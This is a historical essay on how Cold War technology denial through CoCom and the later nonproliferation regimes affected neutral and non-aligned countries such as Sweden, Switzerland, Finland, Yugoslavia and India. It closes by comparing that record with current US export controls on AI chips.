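# Effects of Cold War technology denial on countries between the blocs, and what they suggest about AI chip controls

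## The control regimes and the countries between the blocs

Technology denial means refusing, delaying or placing conditions on the sale of a technology to limit another state's military capability. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies practised it against the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, mainly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. From the 1970s onward, supplier governments also denied technology to states they suspected of developing nuclear weapons or missiles. Many countries, including Sweden, Finland, Yugoslavia, India and Brazil, belonged to neither alliance. These countries between the blocs relied on Western suppliers for much of their advanced equipment, so controls aimed at the Soviet Union also affected them.

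### How CoCom worked

The United States imposed strict controls on trade with the communist countries in 1948 and wanted its allies to do the same, since an embargo would achieve little if British or French firms filled the orders. American, British and French officials agreed on the outline and then approached other European governments. They completed the framework in November 1949, and CoCom started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. It eventually had seventeen: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

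No treaty bound the members. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted whether they had ever put their understanding in writing. Secrecy was useful because publicity might have forced some European governments to withdraw. In the early years, American aid held the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but the members stayed in the group.

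According to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies expert panel's review of US policy, NATO governments judged that they could not match the Warsaw Pact in troops and conventional weapons, and relied on better technology to make up the difference. That strategy committed them to controlling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

CoCom members kept three lists. They argued little over the first two, which covered munitions and nuclear materials and reactors. Most disputes were over the third, the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. In the 1970s the industrial list had three grades. Members sold top-grade goods to communist states only by special exception, middle-grade goods in limited quantities, and lowest-grade goods on condition that the exporting government monitored how the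 buyer used them. CoCom never published the lists, but some members published almost identical national lists, so outsiders could infer most of the contents. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced one estimate that the embargo list had 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958.

CoCom's decisions required that no member object. This rule applied to changes in the lists, the choice of forbidden destinations and individual sales. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed machine to Poland, it applied to the French government, which could then ask the other members for an exception at one of their weekly meetings. They usually agreed. In 1977 they refused 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. CoCom could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the rules through its own law, and could go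 ahead with a sale that the others had rejected by declaring a national interest. One American official counted about a dozen such cases in thirty years.

### Licences, and who granted them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. It may cover one shipment or a continuing series, and it may carry conditions on who uses the item and for what. The exporter applies to its own government, which makes the decision. The foreign buyer can supply documents, such as a declaration of intended use or a certificate from its own government, but takes no part in the decision.

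In the United States around 1990, the Commerce Department licensed dual-use goods and the State Department licensed munitions. The Defense Department reviewed applications that carried a risk of diversion, in which controlled goods pass through a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one. The Energy Department advised on items with nuclear uses. Congress also required officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether a restricted buyer could get a comparable product, in sufficient quantity, from a supplier not bound by the controls. If officials found such a supplier, the government might lift the control.

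For a country between the blocs, these national offices mattered more than the meetings in Paris. CoCom's members voted on sales to communist destinations, but each government normally decided alone on its exports to countries such as Sweden or India. The National Academies panel found that most members rarely restricted such sales, apart from munitions and items useful for nuclear, chemical or missile programs. The United States was stricter. It also applied a re-export control, which barred anyone from passing on American goods, or foreign products containing or made with them, without its permission. A French firm reselling an American item had to apply to the US government, just as an American firm would. No other CoCom member had a comparable rule.

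The Commerce Department closed 81,066 licence cases in 1989 and rejected 484 of them, about six in a thousand. That rate understates the controls' effect. Officials returned another 5,677 applications without a decision. An earlier National Academies panel said in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* that most firms tried to avoid the expense and lost goodwill of a rejected application, so some sales presumably never reached a licensing officer. Licensing also delayed sales. For non-communist countries outside CoCom, a routine case took an average of seven working days in 1989, and a case that Commerce referred to other agencies took fifty.

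### From the Soviet bloc to weapons proliferation

India's nuclear test of 1974 gave supplier governments a second reason to refuse sales. Seven of them met in London to tighten their export rules, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* recounts, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group issued guidelines for nuclear exports in 1978 and, according to its *The History of the NSG*, extended them to dual-use equipment in 1992. The guidelines were meant to keep civilian supplies out of nuclear explosives and out of facilities without safeguards. Safeguards are conditions on how an exported item is used, such as access limits, logs and inspections.

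In 1987 the seven largest Western economies formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which its members describe as an informal political understanding. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, with a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket, including a space launcher, that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The members say the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs", but they also acknowledge that the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile.

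These arrangements changed the position of some developing countries. Under CoCom, the concern was that goods might leak from India to the Soviet Union, but under the new arrangements it was India's own laboratories. In 1991 the National Academies panel named Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as the countries of proliferation concern that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

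CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Davis (1994), in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World*, told the US Senate as Under Secretary of State that the embargo now risked holding back the Russian reforms that the West wanted to help. She also said that US officials reviewed 27,000 dual-use licence applications in 1993, down from about 120,000 a year in the mid-1980s. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, adds two motives for closing it, the members' worries about their own competitiveness and a feeling that the United States dominated the organisation.

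Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, did not agree on its basic rules until July 1996. Members maintain common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales, but none can veto another's export. According to the Arrangement, it had 33 founding members, including Russia. The European neutrals Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland were also founders, and so joined the system they had officially avoided for four decades.

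### Which countries stood between

In the 1980s a CoCom subcommittee reviewed about twenty non-member countries and sorted them by their sympathy with CoCom's aims and the strength of their controls. It placed Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland among neutral states that did not share CoCom's objectives but applied some controls, and India, Singapore and Malaysia among states that applied few or none. The subcommittee was interested in technology leaks. Grouping the countries by what they needed from the West is a better guide to how the controls affected them, and it gives roughly three groups.

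The European neutrals were industrial economies. Sweden and Switzerland could make many of the goods that CoCom embargoed, which gave them bargaining power, but their factories needed American technology and raw materials. Both governments reached informal understandings with Washington in 1951. In *East-West Trade*, Lay (1950) circulated a State Department study on the limits of American leverage to the US National Security Council. According to the study, refusing licences would affect only the goods that a country bought from the United States, and would not by itself stop the country from exporting what it made at home.

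Finland was more exposed because it depended on both sides. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), which draws on American, British, Swedish, Finnish and CoCom archives, reports that communist countries took a fifth to a quarter of Finnish exports in the early Cold War. Western governments let Finland buy what it needed for normal peacetime use, watched the shipments closely and mostly refused to sell it munitions.

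Yugoslavia was a communist state that broke with Moscow in 1948. At first CoCom's members treated it much as they treated Finland and Austria. In 1951 the United States, Britain and France dropped most of their restrictions because they had decided to support Yugoslavia against a growing Soviet military threat. Its access to Western technology therefore depended on a political judgement by Western governments, which could change again.

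The non-aligned developing states had the least to bargain with. India and Brazil had some capable laboratories and ambitious engineers, but they depended on a few foreign suppliers for the most advanced equipment, and their nuclear and space programs gave those suppliers a reason to refuse to sell. Brazil was only loosely non-aligned, since it had signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1947, but it is included here because it was outside CoCom and, like India, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

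### Three effects, and what to compare them with

Controls could change three things in a country of this kind. The first is access, meaning what it could buy, how soon and on what conditions. The second is alignment, which covers moves toward the West, such as adopting Western export rules, and moves toward the Soviet Union as an alternative supplier. The third is domestic industry, meaning the products the country tried to make for itself because it could not buy them or feared that it soon could not.

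Any of these counts as an effect of the controls only if the country would have bought, chosen or built something different without them. That is hard to establish, as Swiss trade shows. Switzerland agreed in 1951 to limit its strategic exports to the East, and its trade with the Soviet Union was low in the following years. But Jensen-Eriksen notes that this trade had been falling since 1949, and that in 1952 Swiss exporters did not fill the quotas the agreement left them. Soviet bureaucracy and a lack of interest in Eastern European goods also discouraged them. The agreement did reduce machine exports, but most of the remaining decline might have happened anyway.

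The obvious remedy is to compare countries that faced denial with countries that did not, and it can mislead badly. Suppose that states under strict controls spend 10 units on computer research and other states spend 3. The gap is 7. If the first group has weapons programs and would have spent 8 without any controls, the controls added only 2. In general:

*observed gap = effect of the controls + gap that would have existed anyway*

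Suppliers refused sales to governments that were already building reactors and rockets, and such governments tend to want their own industries whether or not foreigners will sell to them. A simple comparison of countries that were denied technology with countries that were not will therefore overstate the effect of denial, because it will include factories that owed more to the weapons program.

Scholars of economic sanctions have met the same problem. Nooruddin, in a paper submitted in 2001, jointly modelled whether sanctions were imposed and whether they succeeded, and found that the unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed. Looking only at imposed sanctions therefore gives a distorted picture of what sanctions can do. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed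 to halt nuclear weapons programs already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The states with the most to lose gave up the idea early, so they never appear in a list of sanctions cases.

Both authors studied penalties meant to change a government's policy, a narrower subject than licensing. Their results do not apply directly to a neutral country waiting for a computer, but the same caution is needed. Evidence about order and timing can help, such as whether a factory was planned before or after a refusal, whether the buyer found another supplier, and what happened when the supplier relented. Comparison with a similar country under looser controls is also useful, though with so few cases a close match is rare.

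Interest in this record has revived because the United States now restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems, and its rules have reached well beyond China. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was never enforced and has since been mostly rescinded, sorted every country into one of three tiers. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, called for a new CoCom directed at China but warned that the old one had an easier task because the Soviet and Chinese economies were largely closed to the West. China now trades with nearly every country, which leaves far more countries with something to lose from a break with either China or the United States.

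## How controls reached countries that had not joined them

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because both governments considered membership incompatible with neutrality. International law left them free to trade with the Soviet Union in peacetime, but by the summer of 1951 both had promised the United States that they would restrict that trade.

In this bargaining, the US government delayed or refused export licences for American metals, machinery or technology that a neutral country needed. The neutral government then quietly agreed to limit its own sales to the East, expecting the US to start granting licences again.

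A neutral government could promise two things. The first was to stop re-exports, so that an American machine sold to a firm in Stockholm did not end up in Leningrad. The second was to withhold its own country's products from the Soviet bloc, even though no American had made or sold them. Neutral governments gave the first promise fairly readily. They resisted the second, which meant lost orders for their manufacturers and was much harder to reconcile with neutrality.

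The United States wanted the cooperation of both Sweden and Switzerland. If a Swiss firm could sell Czechoslovakia a machine that a French firm was barred from selling, the French firm lost the order and the embargo on that machine still failed. As Jensen-Eriksen explains, European members of CoCom were therefore unwilling to embargo goods that a neutral country could supply. Czechoslovak officials tried to obtain embargoed goods through Switzerland and Sweden in the early 1950s. According to Hansard (1951), a British minister told the House of Commons in March 1951 that Britain did not want its export controls "frustrated by the actions of other governments". He said that talks with the Swedes and the Swiss were continuing.

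### Sweden and Switzerland, 1950–1951

In May 1950 the US embassy in Stockholm knew little about Swedish trade with the East. Matthews (1950), in *The Ambassador in Sweden (Matthews) to the Secretary of State*, reported that this trade was above its pre-war level and that part of the growth was in strategic goods such as ball and roller bearings. Sweden had issued an export control decree in November 1949, but the embassy had only "vague assurances" about how officials would apply it. The British were little help, and embassy staff thought the British ambassador cared mainly about settling a dispute over some mines, even if the settlement sent more bearings to Czechoslovakia.

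Sweden had solid reasons to keep trading with the Soviet bloc. *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a State Department paper for the National Security Council from the spring of 1951, put Polish coal and coke first. Sweden could also pay for eastern goods without spending scarce dollars, hoped to get compensation for property that communist governments had nationalised, and did not want to raise tension in the Baltic.

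In October 1950 the Swedish government agreed to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. It added that Sweden sold its own "war materials" only to traditional customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. Neither statement covered bearings and other dual-use products made in Sweden.

The US government responded by limiting and delaying sales of strategic materials to Sweden, so that Sweden's supply depended on what it did with its bearings. Washington had few other ways to apply pressure. Sweden had received only loans and conditional grants and did not plan to ask for more, and Switzerland received no direct aid.

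Walton Butterworth, the US ambassador, and Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish cabinet official and later UN Secretary-General, reached an unofficial understanding in June 1951. Sweden gave a general assurance that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and would avoid selling its own there "if possible". The government told Swedish companies to refuse orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless it had approved the sale, and to tell customers that they lacked the capacity or raw materials rather than give the real reason.

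The Swiss had already dealt with most re-exports. Importers could obtain a "blue" import certificate, and the Swiss government then forbade the re-export of the goods it covered. The United States required this certificate for everything it sold to Switzerland, and CoCom's members agreed to require it for the two stricter grades of their industrial list. Switzerland would not join the embargo, but to avoid profiting from it, the Swiss promised to sell the East no more than the "normal" amount of their own strategic products, meaning the level of 1949–50.

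This offer satisfied Britain and France but not the United States. In April 1951 the United States blocked 40 Swiss requests for American goods, as Klaus Ammann recounts in a chapter of Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005). The Swiss government issued a decree on monitoring exports, which Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, dates to 11 June. It also invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid appearing to act only under pressure.

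Harold Linder of the State Department led the delegation, and his telegrams show how far apart the two sides were. Patterson (1951) forwarded the first of them in *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*. The Swiss wanted to license new orders up to the 1949–50 average of about $5 million a year and also to fulfil existing contracts, which were worth about $6 million in 1951 alone. The Americans calculated that exports would then be about twice the 1949–50 level and four times the 1947–48 level. The proposed quotas included about $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds.

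Patterson (1951) relayed Linder's account of the next exchange in a second telegram under the same title. The Swiss argued that the amounts were small, that their certificates already prevented re-exports, and that neutrality required normal trade. Linder said his objective was "no quota", and the Swiss answered that an embargo was "impossible". Heinrich Homberger, the leading figure in the Swiss business federation, then asked what would happen to the Swiss applications for American export licences. Linder replied that he could not possibly recommend approving them. The Americans thought this had shaken the Swiss, who asked for another meeting later that day.

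In July, Jean Hotz, the Swiss trade director, and Linder reached an oral "gentlemen's agreement". Linder dropped the demand for a complete ban and accepted exports in justified cases. The Swiss cut their sales of the most sensitive goods from the "normal" level to an "essential" one. Over the following year, the agreement allowed Swiss firms to sell 8.4 million francs of these goods, and they sold 4.2 million. They also sold 9.7 million francs of less sensitive goods, out of an allowed 65 million.

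The Swiss government ended the 1951 agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists, but kept restricting trade. The CIA's *Switzerland*, a later assessment of Swiss law, describes annual limits on the value of domestically made high technology that Swiss firms could sell to the Soviet bloc, and traces those limits to the agreement.

### Screening in Vienna and Helsinki

Austria and Finland had less freedom to make such bargains. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955 and could undermine any controls the Austrian government set up. Finland bordered the Soviet Union and had to deliver large war reparations to it until 1952. Western governments also worried that harsh restrictions might damage both economies and strengthen local communists. One British official opposed denying Austria many of the prohibited goods because British policy was to build up the Austrian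 economy.

The United States relied instead on supervision inside each country. In both Vienna and Helsinki, an American Screening Committee monitored US shipments with unofficial, secret help from local officials. American and Austrian authorities set up a joint system to block strategic sales as early as 1948. The system weakened in December 1955, when Austria liberalised its trade and its government could no longer track imports and exports closely.

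Finland made no formal or unofficial agreement to follow CoCom's controls, but archives show that American diplomats worked closely with Finnish officials and industrialists. In the early 1950s, the diplomats told CoCom that they had found no evidence that Finns were diverting American goods. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who published the first comprehensive book on CoCom in 1968, had wrongly concluded that Finland's relationship with Moscow made such cooperation unthinkable.

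The Finnish government could block re-exports without announcing a policy, because it already supervised all trade with the Soviet Union for other reasons. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the two governments agreed on annual quotas, Finnish exporters needed official permission for each kind of sale, and the Bank of Finland converted the rubles. Officials could stop an embargoed item at any of these points. They also had an economic motive to keep Western parts out of exports to the East, because Finland paid for the parts in hard currency but received rubles that it could spend only in the Soviet Union.

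Some embargoed Western technology got through the controls. A 1979 internal memorandum of the Finnish security police suggested that "substantial amounts" of it were reaching the Soviet Union through Finland.

Finland did not give way on its own products and kept selling tankers and copper to the Soviet Union, though both worried the Americans. Many of the disputed goods came off the CoCom lists in 1954 and 1958, so by the end of the decade Finnish exports no longer did the embargo much harm. Finland's position probably helped it hold out, since American officials had to weigh any punishment against the risk of pushing the country closer to Moscow, a risk they did not face with Sweden or Switzerland.

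### What the neutrals kept

During the Korean War (1950–1953), neutral countries supplied roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist Europe. At the end of the decade their share was still close to 40 percent. According to Jensen-Eriksen, the share was high because the neutrals had looser restrictions than full CoCom members and because communist governments seem to have regarded small neutral states as less dangerous trading partners.

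East-West trade as a whole had shrunk, so these large shares show that the neutrals lost proportionally less than CoCom's members did, not that they gained. If the members' sales to the East fell from 80 units to 40 and the neutrals' fell from 50 to 40, the neutral share would rise from 38 to 50 percent even though the neutrals were selling less.

Switzerland's eastern trade was at about the level of France's or the Netherlands', although both of those countries belonged to CoCom and Switzerland did not. Ammann's figures in Eloranta and Ojala show that Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade fell from 7.0 percent in 1949 to 3.5 percent in 1953 and 3.3 percent in 1960. Ammann attributes the weak trade to the Soviet bloc's planned economies, which had little demand for Swiss consumer goods, and to better opportunities for Swiss firms elsewhere. Austria and Finland had stronger reasons to trade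 eastward. Austria had old ties to other former Habsburg lands, and Finnish industry had built up its Soviet business on reparations deliveries.

### The price of staying outside

Sweden did not belong to CoCom, yet it may have had less freedom in its trade policy than Denmark, which was a formal member. The Swedish historian Birgit Karlsson, whose work Jensen-Eriksen draws on, concluded that the Danes seem to have followed a relatively independent trade policy, while the Swedes made extensive concessions despite their formal independence.

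The difference came partly from how each country bargained. Under CoCom's unanimity rule, Denmark could vote against an American proposal and look for other small members to join it. In 1951 Denmark used this position to resist pressure on Sweden and Switzerland, and both Denmark and Norway opposed restrictions on Western trade with Finland. Sweden had no vote in CoCom and faced the United States alone, though Danish and Norwegian officials told the Swedes what was happening inside the organization. The Swedes and the Swiss consulted each other, but the neutrals never formed a bloc. Sweden even sent CoCom reports on its strategic exports to Finland.

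A country outside CoCom also had to keep proving that it was reliable. The Swedish bearing maker SKF, which had come under direct American pressure, cut its trade with the Eastern bloc more than its competitors in CoCom countries did. Polish buyers who could not get bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead, and complained that the Swedes were stricter than CoCom's own members.

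The comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in more than membership. SKF's bearings were among the goods the United States most wanted to keep from the Soviet bloc, so Sweden might have come under heavy pressure inside CoCom as well. Bearings may also be an extreme case, since neutrals' restrictions were generally looser than members'. As late as 1979, *Multilateral Export Control Policy* described Swedish and Swiss cooperation with CoCom as "somewhat unpredictable", which suggests both governments kept some discretion. Karlsson's argument is more convincing about bargaining power than about the total volume of trade. As she puts it, the United States cared about the contents of the policy and Sweden about its form, and in return Sweden could still say in public that it had not joined the controls.

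### Pressure and conviction

The simplest explanation for why the neutrals cooperated is that the United States could refuse them materials they could not easily replace. But many of the people involved also disliked the Soviet Union and may have wanted to help. A British Foreign Office official, E. A. W. Bullock, thought that the Swiss were protecting their Western trade but were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". Ireland had almost no eastern trade to lose, so its politicians could easily show their anti-communism. Finnish industrialists who sold a great deal to the Soviet Union also paid for anti-communist campaigns at home, and cooperating with American officials let them show that they belonged to the West.

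The order of events helps to separate the two motives. Sweden gave its first assurances before the United States began withholding materials, and Switzerland offered to keep to "normal" exports before the blocked requests of April 1951. Conviction could explain these early steps, but so could fear of such measures. In autumn 1950, leaders of the Swiss business federation agreed that Switzerland had to act on its own, if only to keep the Americans from harassing individual Swiss companies.

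The later and larger concessions fit coercion much better. Sweden did not promise to avoid selling its own strategic goods to the East until American supplies had slowed, and Switzerland did not go below its "normal" level of trade until the United States had blocked its requests. The Swiss called an embargo impossible, heard that their licences would not be approved, and within three weeks settled for less trade than they had defended. Anti-communism probably made officials more willing to carry out such arrangements once they existed, but there is little evidence that it would have produced the terms of 1951 by itself.

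Sweden had a further reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson, in another chapter of Eloranta and Ojala, report that Sweden made 90 percent of its military equipment itself between 1945 and 1973. It could not have done so without foreign technology, mostly American, which it obtained under a series of agreements beginning in 1952. They consider technology the Western powers' most important means of influencing Swedish trade with the East. This dependence also gave the United States a say in Sweden's sales to countries unconnected to the Soviet bloc.

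### The Viggen

In the 1970s the Indian Air Force wanted a strike aircraft to replace its ageing British-built Canberras and Hunters. It considered the Viggen, made by the Swedish company Saab-Scania; the French Mirage F1; and the Jaguar, which Britain was offering. India planned to buy some aircraft outright and build more at home, so it also needed the right to manufacture the engine.

Sweden could not grant that right alone. Sher Singh, India's minister of state for defence, told the upper house of parliament in August 1978 that Swedish industry made the engine under licence from the American company Pratt & Whitney (Rajya Sabha 1978). The aircraft also contained many American parts. Under US re-export controls, Sweden needed permission to sell those parts to a third country and to pass on the engine licence. The United States now uses the same principle to control some AI chips made abroad.

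Washington refused twice, first in August 1976, according to American diplomatic cables examined by the Indian newspaper The Hindu. The first refusal covered any version of the Viggen with classified American components, and any transfer of the American technology in its engine, navigation system and weapons for production in India. Swedish officials took this calmly, telling the Americans that the sale mattered less to them than cooperation with the United States on military research.

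The Swedes asked again, and in May 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told President Carter that he had decided to refuse. A few months later, Vance explained in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that the United States was restraining arms sales to South Asia and would not itself sell equivalent aircraft to India or Pakistan. Robert Blackwill, another American official, did not see the point of refusing. He wrote in an undated note that the Viggen would not win the competition anyway and would not decide whether India got a strike aircraft.

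Sher Singh told parliament that the Jaguar and the Mirage were still available and that the United States "does not come into the picture" for either. When a member asked whether the government would approach the socialist countries instead, he said it had no such plan. India chose the Jaguar in October 1978. *‘I think we cannot refuse the order’* (Craig, 2015) reports that India bought 40 from Britain for £260 million and planned to build more than 150 others under licence.

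The United States had tried to stop that sale too. American officials warned the British in December 1977 that it could set off an arms race between India and Pakistan, and Carter wrote to the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, to discourage the purchase. The British government went ahead because it wanted the export earnings and jobs, and expected France to take the order if Britain withdrew. The United States could only argue with Britain because, unlike in Sweden's case, it had no licence to withhold. Because of what each country had put into its aircraft, Britain, an American ally, was freer to sell them than neutral Sweden was.

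The refusal left India with two bidders instead of three, and perhaps with less bargaining power. It does not seem to have delayed India's decision, since Sher Singh denied that the government was waiting for the Swedish-American talks to end. It is uncertain whether Sweden would otherwise have won the order. A Swedish diplomat had claimed in 1975 that Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, had ruled out the Jaguar and was choosing between the Viggen and the Mirage, but he had an interest in saying so, and by 1978 a different government was making the decision.

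American restrictions did affect the Jaguar in one respect. India wanted an American navigation system for its new aircraft, and Vance refused that too. He explained in a second *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1979) that the United States could hardly supply parts for an aircraft whose sale it had opposed.

Sweden wanted an American engine for its next military aircraft, but US policy had until then allowed only NATO allies to build such advanced engines into their own aircraft. In August 1978 Vance recommended an exception, partly to repair the damage that the Viggen refusal had done to relations with Sweden, and Carter approved it the following month. One of the conditions was that Sweden use the engine and its technology only for its own armed forces and not export them. Vance noted in his memorandum that the new aircraft would probably be uneconomic to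 produce without foreign sales, so Sweden might later ask for permission to export it.

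## Better access in return for adopting controls

The United States withheld export licences from Sweden and Switzerland in 1951, but it had also been using licences to reward Yugoslavia since 1949. In 1985 Congress wrote a similar exchange into law, offering faster licensing to countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls.

### Yugoslavia after the break with Moscow

After Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, the Soviet Union and its allies imposed an economic boycott on it. On 18 February 1949, President Truman approved a relaxation of American export controls for Yugoslavia. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Yugoslavia* (1949), a State Department telegram, shows that officials wanted Tito, the Yugoslav leader, to be strong enough to go on resisting Moscow and to stop helping the communist guerrillas in Greece. They told the ambassador to raise the subject of Greece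 once the Yugoslavs had seen concrete benefits, and not to demand a promise at the outset. A second telegram with the same title and year adds that officials would decide each request separately and that they completely excluded only goods related to aviation.

The test case was a blooming mill, a machine that rolls steel ingots into bars for further processing. According to State Department (1949) records, Yugoslavia offered $6 million worth of copper and lead on condition that it could buy the mill, which cost about $3 million. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, objected. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, replied in *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Johnson)* (1949) that the mill would add at most 150,000 tons to Yugoslavia's capacity for finished steel, less than 1 percent of the combined capacity of Yugoslavia and the Soviet bloc. He added that the mill would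 take at least a year to arrive, and that the United States could stop the shipment at any point before then. Acheson thought refusing was riskier. If the Yugoslavs decided that the West would sell them only consumer goods, Tito might fall and the country might return to Soviet control. Truman sided with Acheson, according to Time's *Foreign Relations a Little Closer*.

Acheson still intended to keep close control of major capital equipment, because he did not want to help Yugoslavia industrialise any more than American political aims required. The United States also continued to refuse similar mills to Poland and Czechoslovakia. Tito had already announced the closing of the Greek frontier when Acheson wrote. The prospect of licences may have encouraged Tito's decision, but so may the Soviet boycott, which had tightened sharply in the same period, and it is hard to separate their effects.

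When the United States, Britain and France dropped most of their restrictions on trade with Yugoslavia in 1951, CoCom's members also stopped reporting their strategic exports to the country, Jensen-Eriksen notes. The chief remaining concern was re-export. From 1955 Yugoslavia issued end-use certificates on request, promising that American goods would stay in the country. Late in 1957, American officials found signs that two shipments of borax, an industrial mineral, were on their way to the Soviet bloc. The Yugoslavs kept or recalled most of the borax, but the American embassy in Belgrade asked for stronger guarantees.

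CoCom's *Yugoslav Trade Controls and Documentation* (1960) shows how detailed the talks were. The English version of the certificate promised that the buyer would not re-export the goods "without end-use certificate", which seemed to allow re-export with one. The Yugoslavs agreed to cross out those words. They also agreed to confirm deliveries, check on users when asked, and allow no re-exports without approval from the US Commerce Department. The Americans wanted certificates issued in duplicate to protect against forgery, but the Yugoslavs refused, saying that their watermarked paper was hard enough to copy. American officials also checked whether the quantities in each application were reasonable for an economy of Yugoslavia's size.

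Yugoslavia's record of complying with export controls did not protect it from a general tightening. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis and under pressure from Congress, the United States suspended export licensing for the Soviet bloc and Yugoslavia until October. In *U.S. Policy and Assistance Programs Toward Yugoslavia*, Secretary of State Rusk (1962) advised President Kennedy to treat Yugoslavia like any other country outside the bloc, so long as its own controls remained broadly consistent with the embargo. According to an annex to the paper, the Commerce Department was still judging Yugoslav applications by separate and poorly defined standards. American officials knew of no diversion through Yugoslavia since the borax case.

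### Leaks through the neutrals, and section 5(k)

During the détente of the late 1960s and 1970s, the United States gave the European neutrals little trouble over export controls. But in 1976 a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended selling neutral countries only the technology that the United States would also sell to the Soviet Union. The proposal had little effect until Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In October 1981, under President Reagan, the US Customs Service started Operation Exodus to combat the smuggling of high technology to the East, and by 1983 it had 300 agents working on this full time.

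Datasaab, a Swedish computer company, had already embarrassed Sweden. In the 1970s it sold the Soviet Union an air traffic control system containing American components, and US investigators concluded that these were better than its re-export licence allowed. The company paid a fine of about $3 million in 1984.

In 1982 the Swedish government made its Defence Materiel Administration responsible for issuing end-use certificates for sensitive American computers. Officials inspected the buyer's premises before the licence application went forward and again every twelve months. The National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, based on visits in early 1986, attribute much of the change in Swedish attitudes to publicity about diversions, such as that of VAX computers. Customs officers seized those computers in late 1983, so the case may explain the further rules that Sweden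 announced later, but not the 1982 system. The Datasaab case more likely prompted the 1982 system. According to the delegation, "techno-bandits" who set up companies in Sweden solely to re-export forbidden goods were more often to blame for diversions than the country's large manufacturers.

American officials also made threats. Jensen-Eriksen reports that in 1984 they warned Austria that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" unless it tightened its re-export controls. A Swedish government board calculated that an American embargo would push Sweden back to the age of the horse and carriage.

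Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, as Congress amended it in 1985, offered countries that introduced controls comparable to CoCom's the same licensing treatment as CoCom members. Their companies could buy less sensitive controlled goods under a general licence, without applying for each shipment, and applications for other goods would be approved automatically after 15 or 30 days. Diplomats called this "Gold Card" status. Recent American chip deals with Gulf states involve a similar exchange of access for safeguards.

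The United States asked governments outside CoCom for four things:

- to stop re-exports of CoCom-controlled goods that the original supplier had not authorised;
- to monitor how Soviet-bloc buyers used the goods that suppliers did allow through;
- to control equivalent products made at home;
- to cooperate in enforcement.

A government that accepted all four would in effect have adopted CoCom's list. The National Academies panel reported in 1987 that no agreement had yet come close to that. The European neutrals had accepted controls on selected imports but, in most cases, not on their own products. Sweden and Switzerland had sought roughly the same limit in 1951.

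### Austria and Finland

Austria adopted a new export control law at the end of 1984. The law applied the country of origin's restrictions to each imported item, including American re-export licensing. This let Austria enforce other governments' rules without accepting CoCom's list. Austrian officials told the National Academies delegation that accepting the list was politically impossible for a neutral state. Enforcement was limited. Customs officers could act against mislabelled goods in transit but lacked the staff to find them without a tip-off.

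Finland had a harder time. In 1984 its armed forces tried to buy American night sights for anti-tank missiles, and Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind many of the new restrictions, tied the sale to Finnish re-exports. Yet American officials repeatedly told the Finns in private that no substantial leaks were occurring through Finland. Jensen-Eriksen explains the pressure by its effect on other countries. Like CoCom's European members in the 1950s, Perle worried that neutrals would take the orders that allied firms had to refuse. Once one neutral accepted controls in return for better access, its rivals would have a reason to follow.

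The dispute was most serious over two research submersibles, able to dive to six kilometres, that the Finnish company Rauma-Repola agreed to build for the Soviet Union in May 1985. The company had kept the CIA informed, and American officials raised no objection until February 1986. They then warned that the Soviet Union could use the vessels to cut Western cables or remove the devices that tracked its submarines, and they froze export licences for Finland. The Finnish government replied that it had no legal power to stop a private company from selling Finnish technology. The United States eventually agreed to let Rauma-Repola deliver both vessels, late and with reduced performance, on condition that it took no further orders.

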